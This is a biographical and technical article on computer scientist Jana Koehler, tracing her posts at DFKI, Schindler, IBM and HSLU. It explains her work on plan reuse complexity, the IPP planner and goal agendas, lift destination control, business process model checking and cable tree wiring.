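# Jana Koehler: career and research in artificial intelligence

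## Education, posts and honours in the institutional record

Jana Koehler is a computer scientist who works on AI planning and scheduling. She is a professor at the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts (HSLU) in Switzerland. She took her doctorate in Saarbrücken in 1994, worked for the lift maker Schindler and for IBM, and in 2019 spent nine months as chief executive of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Her name is spelled Köhler on her doctoral thesis, but she has published almost everything else as Koehler, the usual spelling without the umlaut.

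### AI planning, DFKI and HSLU

AI planning is the automatic search for a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a stated goal. Someone describes the world to the program as a list of facts, each either true or false, and adds the possible actions. Every action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it changes. For example, a lift is at the ground floor, and a passenger on the fourth floor is waiting to go to the second. The actions are moving to a floor, letting a passenger in and letting a passenger out. Letting the passenger in has the precondition that the lift and the passenger are on the same floor. A correct plan is to move to the fourth floor, let the passenger in, move to the second floor and let the passenger out. The planner finds this sequence from the descriptions alone, without a rule written for this particular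 case.

Planning is difficult because a world with *n* such facts can have up to 2ⁿ possible states. Thirty facts allow more than a billion, and a useful planner must examine only a tiny fraction of them. The effort is worthwhile because the same program can work on lifts or factory robots once it has a description of the actions. A course outline from Heidelberg University calls automated planning "a universal language for action-choice problems". In scheduling, which is closely related, the steps are mostly known in advance and the task is to settle their order and timing.

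DFKI, where Koehler began and later returned, is a non-profit public-private partnership founded in 1988. KI-Campus' *Deutsches Forschungszentrum für Künstliche Intelligenz GmbH*, a profile on a German learning platform, lists twenty research departments, eight competence centres and eight "living labs", and describes work ranging from application-oriented basic research to prototypes and patentable solutions. Companies own shares in DFKI, and the reinsurer Munich Re had just become a shareholder when DFKI (2019) published its March newsletter. The German federal government and the states of Saarland and Rhineland-Palatinate began investing in AI research in the 1980s, according to DFKI's (2019) account of the ceremony that marked Koehler's arrival. The centre hired its thousandth employee in 2018.

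HSLU (Hochschule Luzern in German) is a university of applied sciences that prepares students for professional work and does applied research, often with companies. Swiss universities of this type award bachelor's and master's degrees but not doctorates, which come from traditional universities. HSLU's seven schools include computer science, business, social work and music. The computer science campus is in Rotkreuz, in the canton of Zug.

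### Career

The most complete single account of Koehler's career is the short biography DFKI (2019) issued when she became chief executive. It gives dates for her early years at DFKI and her return, but not for Schindler, IBM, the research stays or her first appointment in Lucerne. University lists and bibliographies narrow down some of the missing dates. In the table, "not found" means that no source located so far gives the date or role.

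| Dates | Institution | Role or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | Not found | First degree |
| 1990–1996 | DFKI, Saarbrücken | Research assistant |
| 1994 | Saarland University | Doctorate (Dr.-Ing.) |
| Not found | Universities of Linköping, Maryland, Berkeley and Freiburg | Research stays |
| January 2000 | University of Freiburg | Habilitation thesis |
| Not found; probably around 2000 | Schindler | Role not found |
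| Not found; probably from about 2001 or 2002 | IBM research laboratory, Rüschlikon | Role not found |
| Start not found; before February 2019 | HSLU | Professor of computer science |
| From 1 February 2019; end not found | Saarland University | Chair of artificial intelligence |
| 1 February to 7 November 2019 | DFKI | Chief executive |
| From November 2019; end not found | DFKI, Saarbrücken | Head of the research department "Algorithmic Business and Production" |
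| Return date not found; in post in 2026 | HSLU | Professor and project head |

The largest gap in Koehler's educational record is her first degree. DFKI's biography starts with her research post in 1990, and her own published profile omits her studies. She had probably graduated by 1990, because German research institutes normally hire graduates as research assistants, but this doesn't show which university she attended.

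Her doctorate is much better documented. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Jana Köhler*, an entry in a database of doctorates and their supervisors, she received a Dr.-Ing., the German doctorate in engineering, from Saarland University in 1994. Her adviser was Wolfgang Wahlster, who had held the university's chair of artificial intelligence since 1982 and had been scientific director of DFKI, her employer, since its foundation. Her thesis, *Wiederverwendung von Plänen in deduktiven Planungssystemen* ("Reuse of plans in deductive planning systems"), is about solving new planning problems by adapting stored plans. Infix published it as a 225-page book the same year, according to dblp's *Jana Koehler*, her entry in the standard bibliography of computer science.

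The genealogy entry lists no doctoral students for her. This is weak evidence about whether she supervised any, because the database relies on what people submit, and neither a company laboratory nor HSLU could have awarded the doctorates.

Her publications begin in 1991, a year after she joined DFKI, with a paper on generating and recognising plans that she wrote with Mathias Bauer, Susanne Biundo and others. Several of them also co-wrote later papers with her about PHI, a planning tool for help systems. An independent bibliography page, Linköping University's *Jana Koehler* (1996), still listed DFKI as her affiliation on 5 May 1996, which is consistent with her DFKI end date of 1996. The page only indexes her papers and does not show when she was in Linköping herself.

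#### Freiburg

DFKI's biography lists research stays at Linköping, Maryland, Berkeley and Freiburg. Koehler's connection with Freiburg was closer than this list suggests, because she completed a habilitation thesis there. German universities have traditionally expected this second major thesis of future professors. Hers, dated January 2000, is the earliest of three entries in *Habilitation theses*, a list kept by the University of Freiburg's research group on the foundations of AI. It describes IPP, a planner that could handle limited resources and a richer language for describing actions than the simplest planners accept.

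Other evidence also makes it likely that Koehler spent much of the late 1990s in Freiburg. Her DFKI post ended in 1996, and from 1997 she published with Bernhard Nebel, Yannis Dimopoulos and Jörg Hoffmann on the methods behind IPP. *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings and their Use* (Koehler and Hoffmann, 2011), which first appeared in a journal in 2000, lists in its references a page for the planner under her name on the Freiburg computer science server. It is unclear what position she held there or for exactly how long.

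#### Schindler, IBM and the first Lucerne post

The order of Koehler's next three employers is fairly clear, but the years are not. Her papers on lift control run from 1999 to 2002, and two of them, written with Kilian Schuster in 2000 and Daniel Ottiger in 2002, deal with the use of AI methods. She wrote the first paper, from 1999, with Bernhard Seckinger before the date of her Freiburg thesis. She may well have taken up the subject before she joined Schindler, so the paper is not a reliable guide to when she started there.

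Koehler moved to IBM's laboratory in Rüschlikon, near Zurich, probably in 2001 or 2002. In 2002 she published her first paper on turning business process models (diagrams of the tasks and decisions in a piece of organisational work) into software, and almost everything she published over the next eight years was in that area. She wrote for the *IBM Systems Journal* in 2005 and co-presented an IBM modelling tool at a conference in 2009. DFKI credits her as a co-author of BPMN 2.0, the standard language for such models, which came into force in 2011.

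By then she may already have been in Lucerne. The third international workshop on BPMN was held there in November 2011, and she edited its proceedings with Remco Dijkman and Jörg Hofstetter, who was also her co-author in 2012 and 2015. This evidence would fit a start at HSLU in about 2010 or 2011, though papers often appear a year or more after the work, and a workshop's location doesn't prove where its editor worked. DFKI's biography confirms that she was professor of computer science at HSLU, where her teaching and research centred on AI methods and business process management.

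#### Saarbrücken in 2019 and the return to HSLU

Wahlster, Koehler's former doctoral adviser, retired from his chair at the end of 2018. On 1 February 2019 Koehler succeeded him in the chair of artificial intelligence at Saarland University and as chief executive of DFKI, a post he had held since 1997. The appointment followed an international call and a selection process that had begun in 2017. She managed the centre with its chief financial officer, Walter Olthoff.

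On 7 November 2019 the supervisory board named Antonio Krüger as chief executive, and DFKI (2019) announced that the board and Koehler had agreed to end her appointment as managing director. In a statement carried by the German science news service idw, she said she was leaving the post because it left too little time for her research. She stayed at DFKI to lead a new research department, "Algorithmic Business and Production". Her university chair had come together with the managing directorship, but the announcement concerns only the directorship, so it cannot be used to date the end of the chair.

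A month later, in December 2019, the Swiss white paper *Recommendations for an AI Strategy in Switzerland* by Curioni, Czornomaz and colleagues (2019), which the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences organised, still listed her as a contributor affiliated with DFKI. After that, there is no dated evidence of her employment for some years. She published papers in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and one on the travelling salesman problem in August 2025. The 2025 paper is the latest in *Jana Koehler*, a bibliography by CSAuthors that lists at least 71 papers since 1991. Both this bibliography and dblp give DFKI and HSLU as her affiliations without years, so neither shows when she moved.

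Koehler returned to Lucerne. Hochschule Luzern's *Robocup Smart Manufacturing* lists her as professor and head of a project that runs from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2027. The Gebauer Stiftung, a foundation, funds the project, which supports a student team in a robot competition for automated manufacturing. The team has competed since 2023, but the page does not show who led it in earlier seasons, so her move from Saarbrücken can only be dated to between December 2019 and the start of 2026. She also advises master's students at Hochschule Luzern, whose *Advisors Profil Computer Science* lists her fields as software architecture, AI planning and scheduling, Industry 4.0 (the networking and automation of factories) and robotics.

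### Memberships, offices and honours

Most of what is known about Koehler's membership in professional societies comes from Koehler herself. In *Jana Koehler*, her profile on the site of the scientific publisher PeerJ, she describes herself as a life member of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main international society in the field. She also belongs to the German and Swiss computer science societies. The profile is undated, but she must have written or revised it after November 2014, the latest date it mentions.

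Life membership of AAAI is a paid membership and differs from a fellowship, to which AAAI elects a small number of people in recognition of their work. No fellowship of Koehler's, in AAAI or elsewhere, has been found, nor has any scientific award.

The offices are better evidence of her standing among colleagues, since other people had to choose her for them. In November 2014 she became president of SGAICO, the Swiss Informatics Society's special interest group for artificial intelligence and cognitive science and the Swiss member of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI). Her profile is the only source for the election. *AI in Switzerland* (Dessimoz, Koehler and Stadelmann, 2015), a survey of Swiss research published seven months later, lends some support, as its abstract describes the authors as members of SGAICO's organisational team. EurAI's undated page *SGAICO*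 lists René Schumann as president, so Koehler has clearly not held the office throughout, but the page does not state when her term ended.

She was also president of VFFDFKI, DFKI's alumni association. She lists this role in the same profile, alongside her post in Lucerne, but gives no dates. If the profile dates from her first years at HSLU, as its description of her research suggests, she held the role well after leaving DFKI in 1996 and before she returned to run it.

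Koehler's conference work is better documented, because proceedings name their editors. She co-edited the proceedings of the German AI conference in Aachen in 2002 and of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling in Whistler, Canada, in 2004. The second is the main conference in her original field, though by then her own papers were mostly about business processes. In 2009 she was one of the editors for the international conference on business process management in Ulm.

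## Planning research: theorems and benchmark tests

An AI planner normally solves every problem from scratch, even one it has solved before. In her early work at DFKI, Koehler studied plan reuse as a way to avoid this repetition. Later, with the Freiburg group, she looked for ways to shrink the search.

### Plans as logical proofs

Koehler's doctoral thesis applies plan reuse to deductive planning, where a program finds a plan by proving a logical formula. Koehler (1994), in *Planning from Second Principles*, covers the same subject in English. The formula has this form:

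Plan ∧ preconditions → goals

In words, if the preconditions hold and someone carries out the plan, the goals will come true. "Plan" starts as an empty placeholder. The program has an axiom for each action, stating what the action requires and what it changes. It completes the proof by filling the placeholder with actions. The finished proof therefore supplies a plan and guarantees that the plan works, as long as the axioms describe the actions correctly.

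DFKI used this method in PHI, a tool for help systems that advise people on complicated software. *PHI* (Bauer, Biundo and colleagues, 1992) takes its examples from the UNIX mail program. In one, the task is to list the contents of an open mailbox and then read message *x*. The axiom for reading requires that *x* has not been deleted, but neither the task description nor listing the mailbox establishes this. The planner therefore adds a conditional step, so the plan is to list the mailbox, restore *x* if it is deleted, and then display *x*.

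PHI compared the commands a user typed with a set of possible plans, each with a probability based on a model of that user. Every new command ruled out some of the plans, and PHI could offer to complete the most likely one remaining. If the user's approach was longer than necessary, the planner could work out a shorter one.

The stock of possible plans came partly from plan reuse, which was the job of Koehler's component, MRL ("Modification and Reuse in Logic"). MRL first tried to prove that an old plan already solved the new problem. Two conditions are enough for this:

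- The new preconditions imply the old ones, so the old plan can start.
- The old goals imply the new ones, so the old plan achieves everything required.

If the proof failed, the point of failure showed what to change. Suppose the new task is to list the mailbox, read *x* and then delete it, and the description now includes the fact that *x* has not been deleted yet. The proof fails because the old plan never deletes anything. MRL keeps the listing and reading steps, removes the unnecessary conditional and leaves a gap at the end, which the planner fills with the delete command. The adapted plan also came from a proof, so it was as reliable as a new one. MRL could also adapt plans with loops, such as one that reads and deletes every message from a certain sender.

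### The cost of plan reuse

Experiments with several systems had suggested that reusing an existing plan was faster than planning from scratch. *Plan Modification versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1993) examined whether this held in theory, and *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) extended the analysis and added tests. Both papers used STRIPS, a simple planning language in which each action always has the same effects.

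They focused mainly on "conservative" modification, which keeps as much of the old plan as possible. They turned it into a yes-or-no question: given a new problem, an old plan and a number *k*, is there a solution that keeps at least *k* steps of the old plan?

This question is at least as hard as planning in general, because when the old plan is empty and *k* is zero, it is the same as asking whether the new problem has a solution. For unrestricted STRIPS problems, both questions are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

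Conservative modification can also be harder than planning. Nebel and Koehler found a restricted class of problems for which a program can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists, but conservative modification is NP-complete. No polynomial-time method is known for any NP-complete problem. They proved this result by encoding a logic puzzle in the old plan. For each true-or-false variable, the old plan has one step that removes the option "true" and another that removes "false". The new problem is solvable only if at least one step of each pair is deleted, and the limit on deletions allows only one. Choosing which steps to delete therefore assigns a value to every variable, and the new plan works only if those values solve the puzzle. The result holds even when the old and new problems have identical starting states and their goals differ by a single fact.

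Dropping the conservative requirement doesn't guarantee a gain either, because adapting a plan to even one extra goal isn't always easy. If it were, a planner could start with an empty plan and no goals, then add the goals one by one and adapt the plan each time. It would need only as many adaptations as there are goals, so planning itself would be easy, which contradicts what is known about its difficulty.

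These results concern the worst case and don't show how reuse performs on ordinary problems. Nebel and Koehler expected reuse to save time in some situations. They also argued that existing systems weren't really conservative, because those systems kept whatever steps their planner could use rather than as many as possible. They considered this sensible, and thought a conservative approach made sense mainly when a plan was already under way and changing it had its own drawbacks.

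A reuse system must also find a suitable old plan, which may take a lot of computation. In the blocks world, a standard test in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, the stored plan might be about blocks A, B and C and the new problem about J, K and L. The program then has to work out which block corresponds to which. Finding the best match is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. In the blocks world, it is easy if the goal is a single stack but NP-hard if there are several. A program can find a plan for any blocks problem in polynomial time if the plan needn't be the shortest, so looking for the best old plan can take longer than making a new one.

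The tests confirmed that this was a practical problem. Nebel and Koehler ran MRL and SPA, a reuse system by Steven Hanks and Daniel Weld, and averaged 20 runs for each measurement. The time taken by SPA's general matching method grew exponentially with the number of blocks and was already significant with eight. Reuse never took longer than planning from scratch when the old and new problems both started with every block on the table, but adapting the old plan could take more than five times as long as making a new one when both started with some blocks already stacked.

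MRL saved time on the mail problems, but in the blocks world it was always slower than planning from scratch. Blocks are all of the same type, so there are many possible matches, whereas in the mail problems a message can't match a mailbox. The tests used a narrow range of problems, and SPA ran without its special shortcuts for blocks, so the results are better evidence of where reuse takes extra time than of how often it is worthwhile.

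Koehler's 1994 report proposed a way to search the plan library that took less computation. MRL gave each stored problem an abstract label, which left out particular objects and the order of intermediate goals, and compared labels instead of full descriptions. She designed the labels so that if an old plan solved the new problem outright, its label would always match. A matching label didn't guarantee a solution, so MRL still had to attempt the full proof. Comparing labels in a standard form took polynomial time, but converting a long description into that form could take exponential time. She considered this acceptable because many descriptions were already in that form.

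Later research on plan reuse mostly dropped the requirement to keep as much of the old plan as possible. *Case-Based Merging Techniques in OAKPLAN* (2013) describes a planner that, like most modern reuse systems, may discard any amount of the old plan. It cites tests in which adapting a plan for a similar problem was somewhat faster on average than planning from scratch. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse* (2013) credits Nebel and Koehler with the first complexity analysis of plan reuse. *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* treats the stored plan as a hint that the planner may ignore, and shows that storing extra information with the plan sometimes makes the new problem easier.

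### Planning graphs and IPP

Koehler and colleagues in Freiburg built the planner IPP, which extends Graphplan. Graphplan, by Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst, builds a planning graph before it searches for a plan. The graph has alternating layers of facts and actions. The first layer contains the facts that are true at the start, the second contains every action those facts allow, and the third contains all the facts that could then be true. Facts from earlier layers carry over through "no-ops", dummy actions that keep a fact as it is.

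The graph also records which facts or actions in a layer exclude each other. In the lift example from the previous section, the lift starts at the ground floor. After one step it could be at any floor, so the graph contains all these positions but marks every pair as exclusive. After two steps the passenger from the fourth floor could be inside or the lift could be at the second floor, but not both, because boarding takes up the second step. Both can be true after three steps, and after four the passenger can be out on the second floor. The planner has no reason to search until this point, when it works back from the goal through the layers.

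Building the graph takes much less computation than searching every sequence of actions. From one layer to the next, facts can only appear and exclusions can only disappear, so the graph stops changing after a polynomial number of layers.

*Extending Planning Graphs to an ADL Subset* (Koehler, Nebel and colleagues, 1997) adapted the method to a richer language. ADL, unlike STRIPS, allows conditional effects. For example, moving a lift also moves a passenger, but only if the passenger is inside. STRIPS may need a separate action for every possible group of passengers, while ADL can use a single action in which some effects always apply and others have their own conditions. However, IPP detected few exclusions between conditional effects, so its graphs ruled out less in domains that relied on such effects.

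IPP could also discard facts and actions that seemed irrelevant to the goal, using RIFO, a family of heuristics that Nebel, Dimopoulos and Koehler published in 1997. This made the graph smaller, but RIFO could remove little when a problem had many goals that together involved almost all the facts and actions.

At the 1998 planning competition in Pittsburgh, IPP won the track for problems written in ADL. CSAuthors' bibliography lists Koehler as an author of a 1999 German report on the competition and a 2000 article about it in *AI Magazine*.

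### Goal orderings

The goal agenda, which Koehler and Hoffmann presented in full in 2000, splits a problem into smaller ones by putting its goals in order. Suppose blocks A, B and C are on a table, and the goals are to have A on B and B on C. A robot arm can lift only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. If the arm puts A on B first, it must take A off again before it can move B, so B on C should come first.

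To make this exact, take two goals, X and Y, and consider every reachable state in which X has just become true while Y is still false. Koehler and Hoffmann defined two orderings:

- **Forced:** Y must come before X if no plan can achieve Y from any of these states.
- **Reasonable:** Y should come before X if no plan can achieve Y from any of these states without making X false on the way.

In symbols, let *s* stand for any such state, O for the set of all actions, and O_X for the actions that never make X false. Then:

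Y ≤_f X if and only if, for every *s*, no plan P from O gives Y ∈ Result(*s*, P)

Y ≤_r X if and only if, for every *s*, no plan P from O_X gives Y ∈ Result(*s*, P)

"Before" here includes achieving both goals at the same moment. Every forced ordering is also reasonable, but the reverse isn't true. In the blocks example, putting B on C before putting A on B is reasonable but not forced, because the arm can take A off B. If stacked blocks could not be removed, this ordering would be forced.

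Deciding whether either ordering holds is PSPACE-hard, and therefore at least as hard as planning itself, so a planner would gain nothing by working out the exact orderings first. To prove the hardness result, Koehler and Hoffmann took an arbitrary planning problem and added three actions. The first makes X true, the second then sets up the original starting state, and the third makes Y true once the original goals hold. Y is reachable after X exactly when the original problem has a solution.

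They therefore developed two approximations that take only polynomial time. The more careful one, written ≤_e, expands a planning graph until the graph stops changing, then collects all the facts that exclude X. If every action that could achieve Y without undoing X needs one of those facts, it puts Y before X.

If X is A on B, the excluded facts include the arm holding B. B on C can only be achieved by stacking B on C, which requires the arm to hold B, so B on C goes first. Stacking A on B requires the arm to hold A and B to be clear. B on C rules out neither of these, so A on B is not ordered before B on C. Every ordering that ≤_e finds is reasonable by the definition above, but it can miss some reasonable orderings.

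The faster approximation, ≤_h, collects the facts that every action achieving X makes false, removes those that could become true again, and checks whether Y still looks achievable, all without building a graph. The check goes back only a short way through the preconditions, so it can make mistakes. Koehler and Hoffmann give a small example in which ≤_h puts two goals in the wrong order. Achieving the first goal destroys a fact needed for the second, and the planner fails on a problem that has a solution.

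### From orderings to an agenda

The program compares all pairs of goals and draws an arrow from each goal to those that should follow it. If one goal comes before a second and the second before a third, the program also draws an arrow from the first to the third. It then gives each goal a number equal to its incoming arrows minus its outgoing ones. Goals with the same number form a group, and the group with the lowest number goes first.

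For a tower with A on B, B on C and C on D, the numbers are:

| Goal | Incoming | Outgoing | Number | Place in agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C on D | 0 | 2 | −2 | First |
| B on C | 1 | 1 | 0 | Second |
| A on B | 2 | 0 | 2 | Third |

If some goals have no arrows, the program compares them as a set with the other groups. If this gives no ordering either, it adds them to the last group.

IPP then plans for the first group only. Next it plans for the first and second groups together, starting from the state the first plan would produce, then for the first three from the state that follows, and so on. It keeps the earlier goals on the list because a later step might otherwise undo them. The final plan joins all the partial plans in sequence.

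This can fail if an early plan leads to a deadlock, a state from which the full set of goals is out of reach. Koehler and Hoffmann proved that the agenda is safe on any solvable problem without deadlocks if the planner is complete, meaning that it always finds a plan if there is one. Problems in which every action can be reversed have no deadlocks, and most benchmarks of the time were of this kind. Forced orderings therefore hardly ever occurred in them, and the agenda depended almost entirely on reasonable ones.

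### Benchmark results

Koehler and Hoffmann examined 48 domains with more than 500 problems and found goal orderings in only ten of the domains. The others had a single goal or goals that could be achieved in any order, as in the logistics domain, where the task is to deliver packages. The agenda was therefore useful in only a few domains, but where it applied, the gains could be very large. The faster approximation, ≤_h, was good enough for most of these domains. On a stack of 60 blocks, ≤_e needed 840 seconds to compute the agenda and ≤_h needed less than five, with the same result.

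The table gives total planning times in seconds for Koehler and Hoffmann's tests with ≤_h. The "bw_large" problems come from an existing set of blocks-world tests.

| Problem | IPP alone | With agenda | With agenda and RIFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| bw_large.a | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| bw_large.b | 26.71 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| bw_large.c | Out of memory | 7.34 | 2.42 |
| bw_large.d | Out of memory | 11.62 | 3.74 |
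| Ten blocks, seven robot arms | About 47 | 14 | Under 8 |
| Tower of Hanoi, five discs | 1.57 | 3.10 | No improvement |
| Tower of Hanoi, seven discs | 69.44 | 2,339.94 | No improvement |

On the problem with seven robot arms, IPP tried 52,893 actions without the agenda and 70 with it. RIFO found nothing to discard when it considered all the goals together, but it did once the agenda had divided them. On simple stacking problems, IPP alone needed more than 15 minutes for 13 blocks. With the agenda, it solved problems with 40 blocks in under five minutes, and adding RIFO allowed it to solve problems with 80. At that size, RIFO took up most of the running time and the search for a plan only about 1 percent.

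The agenda sometimes made plans longer. On bw_large.b, the plan grew from 18 actions to 22. In a domain about changing flat tyres, the planner used the agenda to put all the wheels on before tightening any nuts, so it jacked up every wheel but one twice. IPP could handle two flat tyres alone, and only three with the agenda and RIFO. When it took the goals within each group one at a time, it could handle ten, with a plan of 136 actions in about 17 seconds. Koehler and Hoffmann made this optional because it often gave worse results in other domains. In the logistics domain, for example, the planner would deliver packages one by one even if they were going to the same place.

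The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, was the one domain where the agenda made IPP much slower. The agenda correctly put the largest disc first, and IPP still found the same plans, but with seven discs the time rose from just over a minute to 39 minutes. Koehler and Hoffmann couldn't explain this, and they knew no way to predict whether the agenda would help on a given problem. The cause seems to lie in IPP, since the same division cut another planner's time on three discs from 8 seconds to 0.25. That planner was UCPOP.

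Hoffmann's planner FF, which searches forward from the starting state and uses estimates of the distance to the goal, soon used the agenda as well. Forward search suits the agenda because each new search can begin where the last one ended. FF received an award for distinguished performance at the 2000 planning competition and a prize from Schindler for the best results in a lift domain. According to Koehler and Hoffmann, the agenda was crucial for solving blocks problems with 50 blocks, made FF about twice as fast in the lift domain and a scheduling domain, and never slowed it down.

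## Industrial work: lifts, business processes and cable wiring

The lift problem for which FF won Schindler's prize came from Koehler's work at the company. The website of the planning conference ICAPS lists her employer as Schindler Lifts in its entry for IPP in the 2000 planning competition. By then nobody was maintaining IPP, and it was included only for comparison with newer planners.

### Lift destination control

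In an ordinary lift, passengers press a button for up or down and select their floor only once they are inside. With destination control, passengers enter their floor at a terminal before boarding, and the terminal shows them which lift to take. The controller can then assign people going to the same floor to the same lift.

Schindler had destination control well before Koehler arrived. The technology was not generally available until the company introduced its Miconic 10 system, according to *ETD algorithm with destination dispatch and booster options*, which cites a 1990 description of the product. Koehler contributed a new way to control such lifts.

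Once the controller has every passenger's start and destination, controlling the lift becomes a planning problem in which the actions are moving and stopping. In *From Theory to Practice*, Koehler (2001) gives two reasons for using a planner. A fast search can find the best control for any situation that arises in the building, and engineers can add a new service by changing the description of the actions instead of rewriting the control software. Because new passengers keep arriving, the system alternates between planning and acting. The planner was one part of a multi-agent system, a group of programs that each handle part of the job and coordinate with one another.

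Koehler and Daniel Ottiger described this work in "An AI-Based Approach to Destination Control in Elevators", in the autumn 2002 issue of AAAI's *AI Magazine* (vol. 23, no. 3). They surveyed the AI methods that lift companies had already adopted, such as neural networks and fuzzy rules, and presented the planner as a recent development project.

#### The Miconic-10 test problem

Koehler and Kilian Schuster turned the application into a test problem for planners in 2000 and named it Miconic-10 after the product. The full version, which Chalmers, a Swedish university, has on its website, has several kinds of special passenger:

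- Until all VIPs have arrived, the lift may stop only at floors where a VIP gets in or out.
- A non-stop passenger must travel to their floor without a stop on the way.
- Some passengers must not travel in the wrong direction first.
- Some passengers may travel only with an attendant.
- Members of two conflicting groups must never share the lift.
- The doors may not open at a floor that anyone inside is barred from.

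Under these rules, a bad plan can leave passengers stuck in the lift. Suppose one passenger is going to the third floor and is barred from the fifth, while another is going to the fifth and is barred from the third. If both are in the lift, it can't open at either floor, so neither can get out. The lift has to deliver one before it collects the other.

Helmert (2001), in *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation and Manipulation Domains*, showed how much harder the rules make the problem. Without the rules, a program can find a plan in polynomial time, and only deciding whether a sufficiently short plan exists is NP-complete. With them, deciding whether any plan exists is NP-complete. His proof encodes the task of finding a route through a network of one-way links that visits every point exactly once. Floors represent the points and links, and passengers with limited access force the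 lift to follow the links. Four actions per passenger are always enough, because each passenger gets in once and out once, and the lift needs at most one move before each stop.

Helmert also found two mistakes in the problem file, where it departs from Koehler and Schuster's written description. Because of one, the doors never open again if two non-stop passengers with different destinations board together.

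Schindler made the problem public for the 2000 competition, according to ICAPS. Only two planners attempted the most demanding version, which also limited the lift to six people. PropPlan, from Edinburgh, took 1,000 seconds to solve problems of size twenty. TALplanner, from Linköping, solved problems up to size sixty, usually in less than a second. These figures come from The WITAS Project's *TALPlanner Wins First Prize at AIPS Planning Competition*, a report by the winner's laboratory. The two planners did not compete on equal terms, because TALplanner's team had given it advice about the lift problem in advance, while PropPlan had only the problem description.

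A planner's speed on the Miconic-10 test problem is a poor guide to how well it would run a real lift. *Other Applications*, a discussion of test problems for planners, notes that the competition version derived from an actual application but was "extremely simplified", for example by leaving out the arithmetic. It also has a single lift and a fixed list of passengers, so a planner never has to choose between lifts, which is central to destination control. The evidence for Koehler's own control software goes only as far as a development project at Schindler. Miconic 10 was a product, but that doesn't mean her planner ran in the lifts Schindler sold.

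### Business process models

At IBM, Koehler worked on business process models, a different kind of plan that people draw themselves. Such a model might show how an insurer handles a claim, including tasks, decisions and steps that run in parallel. If software is to carry out the process, a mistake in the model becomes a fault in the program.

Two mistakes are typical. Suppose a decision sends each claim to either a junior or a senior assessor, and the two paths then meet at a point that waits for both. Only one assessor ever gets the claim, so the process waits forever, which is called a deadlock. The other mistake occurs when two tasks run in parallel and their paths meet at a point that doesn't wait for both. Everything after that point happens twice, and the insurer might pay the same claim twice. A model without either mistake is called sound.

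The obvious way to check a process is to go through every state it can reach, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parallel branches. Ten branches with three tasks each allow 4¹⁰ combinations of progress, more than a million.

Jussi Vanhatalo, Hagen Völzer and Koehler avoided much of this work by dividing the model into fragments with one entry and one exit. From outside, such a fragment behaves like a single task if it is sound. A program can therefore check the innermost fragments first, replace each with a single task, and move outwards. In the example above, if the ten branches are plain sequences, each shrinks to one task, leaving a simple parallel block that the program can recognise as sound without listing its states. When a check fails, the user also learns which fragment contains the mistake.

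Their method, the refined process structure tree of 2008, finds these fragments in time proportional to the size of the model. It always divides the same model the same way, and a local change to the model changes the division only locally. This makes it suitable for checking a model while someone is editing it. It is also useful for translating diagrams into executable languages that require nested blocks.

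In the first large test, a year earlier, Vanhatalo, Völzer and Frank Leymann, without Koehler, used a coarser division to analyse more than 340 real models made with an IBM modelling tool. They found that a check typically took less than a second. In 2009, Koehler, Völzer, Dirk Fahland and others compared three checking methods, one of them based on fragments, on 735 industrial models from financial services, telecommunications and other fields. A check took a few milliseconds. The checks were therefore fast enough to build into a modelling tool, although the tests don't establish which IBM products included them.

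#### BPMN 2.0

The Object Management Group, an industry consortium, adopted BPMN 2.0 so that companies could exchange process models and agree on what the symbols mean. The standard defines the symbols, describes how a process should behave when software runs it, and sets a file format so that one company's tool can open another's diagrams.

The BPMN 2.0 specification lists Koehler and Völzer among several dozen members of the core teams that contributed to its content. It doesn't attribute sections to individuals, so her own contribution can't be separated from the rest. BPMN 2.0 is the clearest case of practical use in her industrial work, since many software companies have built it into their products.

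### Cable wiring

In Lucerne, Koehler returned to the ordering of actions, this time for a factory machine. Cable trees are branching bundles of cables that carry power and signals between the parts of a product. A VW Golf 7 contains 14 of them, with 1,633 cables in total. People still assemble most cable trees by hand, but the Swiss company Komax makes a robotic machine called the Zeta. It cuts the cables, adds contacts and plugs the ends into housings on a mounting board. Skilled technicians work out the order of insertion, which takes too long if the product changes with every small batch.

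Koehler led a project from 2016 to 2018 to develop software for a Swiss company as a basis for machines that program themselves. Hochschule Luzern's *Unterstützung und Optimierung von Design- und Produktionsprozessen durch Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Supporting and optimising design and production processes with artificial intelligence") describes the project without naming the company. The resulting paper, *Cable Tree Wiring* (Koehler, Bürgler and colleagues, 2020), identifies the machine as Komax's. The journal *Constraints* published the paper in 2021.

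The program receives the positions of the housings and must put all the insertions in order. A cable that is already in place can block the robot arm's way to another hole, so the order must respect four kinds of precedence constraint:

- A strict constraint requires one end to go in before another.
- A soft constraint expresses the same thing as a preference, with a penalty for breaking it.
- An either-or constraint requires at least one of two orderings to hold.
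- A direct-successor constraint applies when a cable is too short for the machine to store its second end. If a certain end goes in first, the other must follow immediately.

Koehler and colleagues give a small example with two two-ended cables, A and B, and a one-ended cable, C. Ends A2 and C must be inserted before B2, and B2 before A1. B1 must be inserted before either C or A1. If B2 is inserted before B1, B1 must come immediately after it. Of the 120 possible orders for the five insertions, only eight satisfy all these rules.

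One of the two best orders is C, A2, B2, B1, A1. The machine plugs in one end of cable A, stores the other end while it deals with cable B, and then returns to A. Storage is undesirable because the arm can get caught in a hanging cable. Travel time, on the other hand, doesn't matter. The arm goes back to the same pick-up point after every insertion, so the total distance is the same in any order. The program therefore minimises

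k³·S + k²·M + k·L + N

where *k* is the number of insertions, S the number of cables that go into storage, M the largest number in storage at once, L the longest stay in storage, counted in insertions, and N the number of broken preferences. The powers of *k* make S the first priority, then M, then L, then N. In the example, S and M are 1 and L is 2, so storage costs 125 + 25 + 10 = 160.

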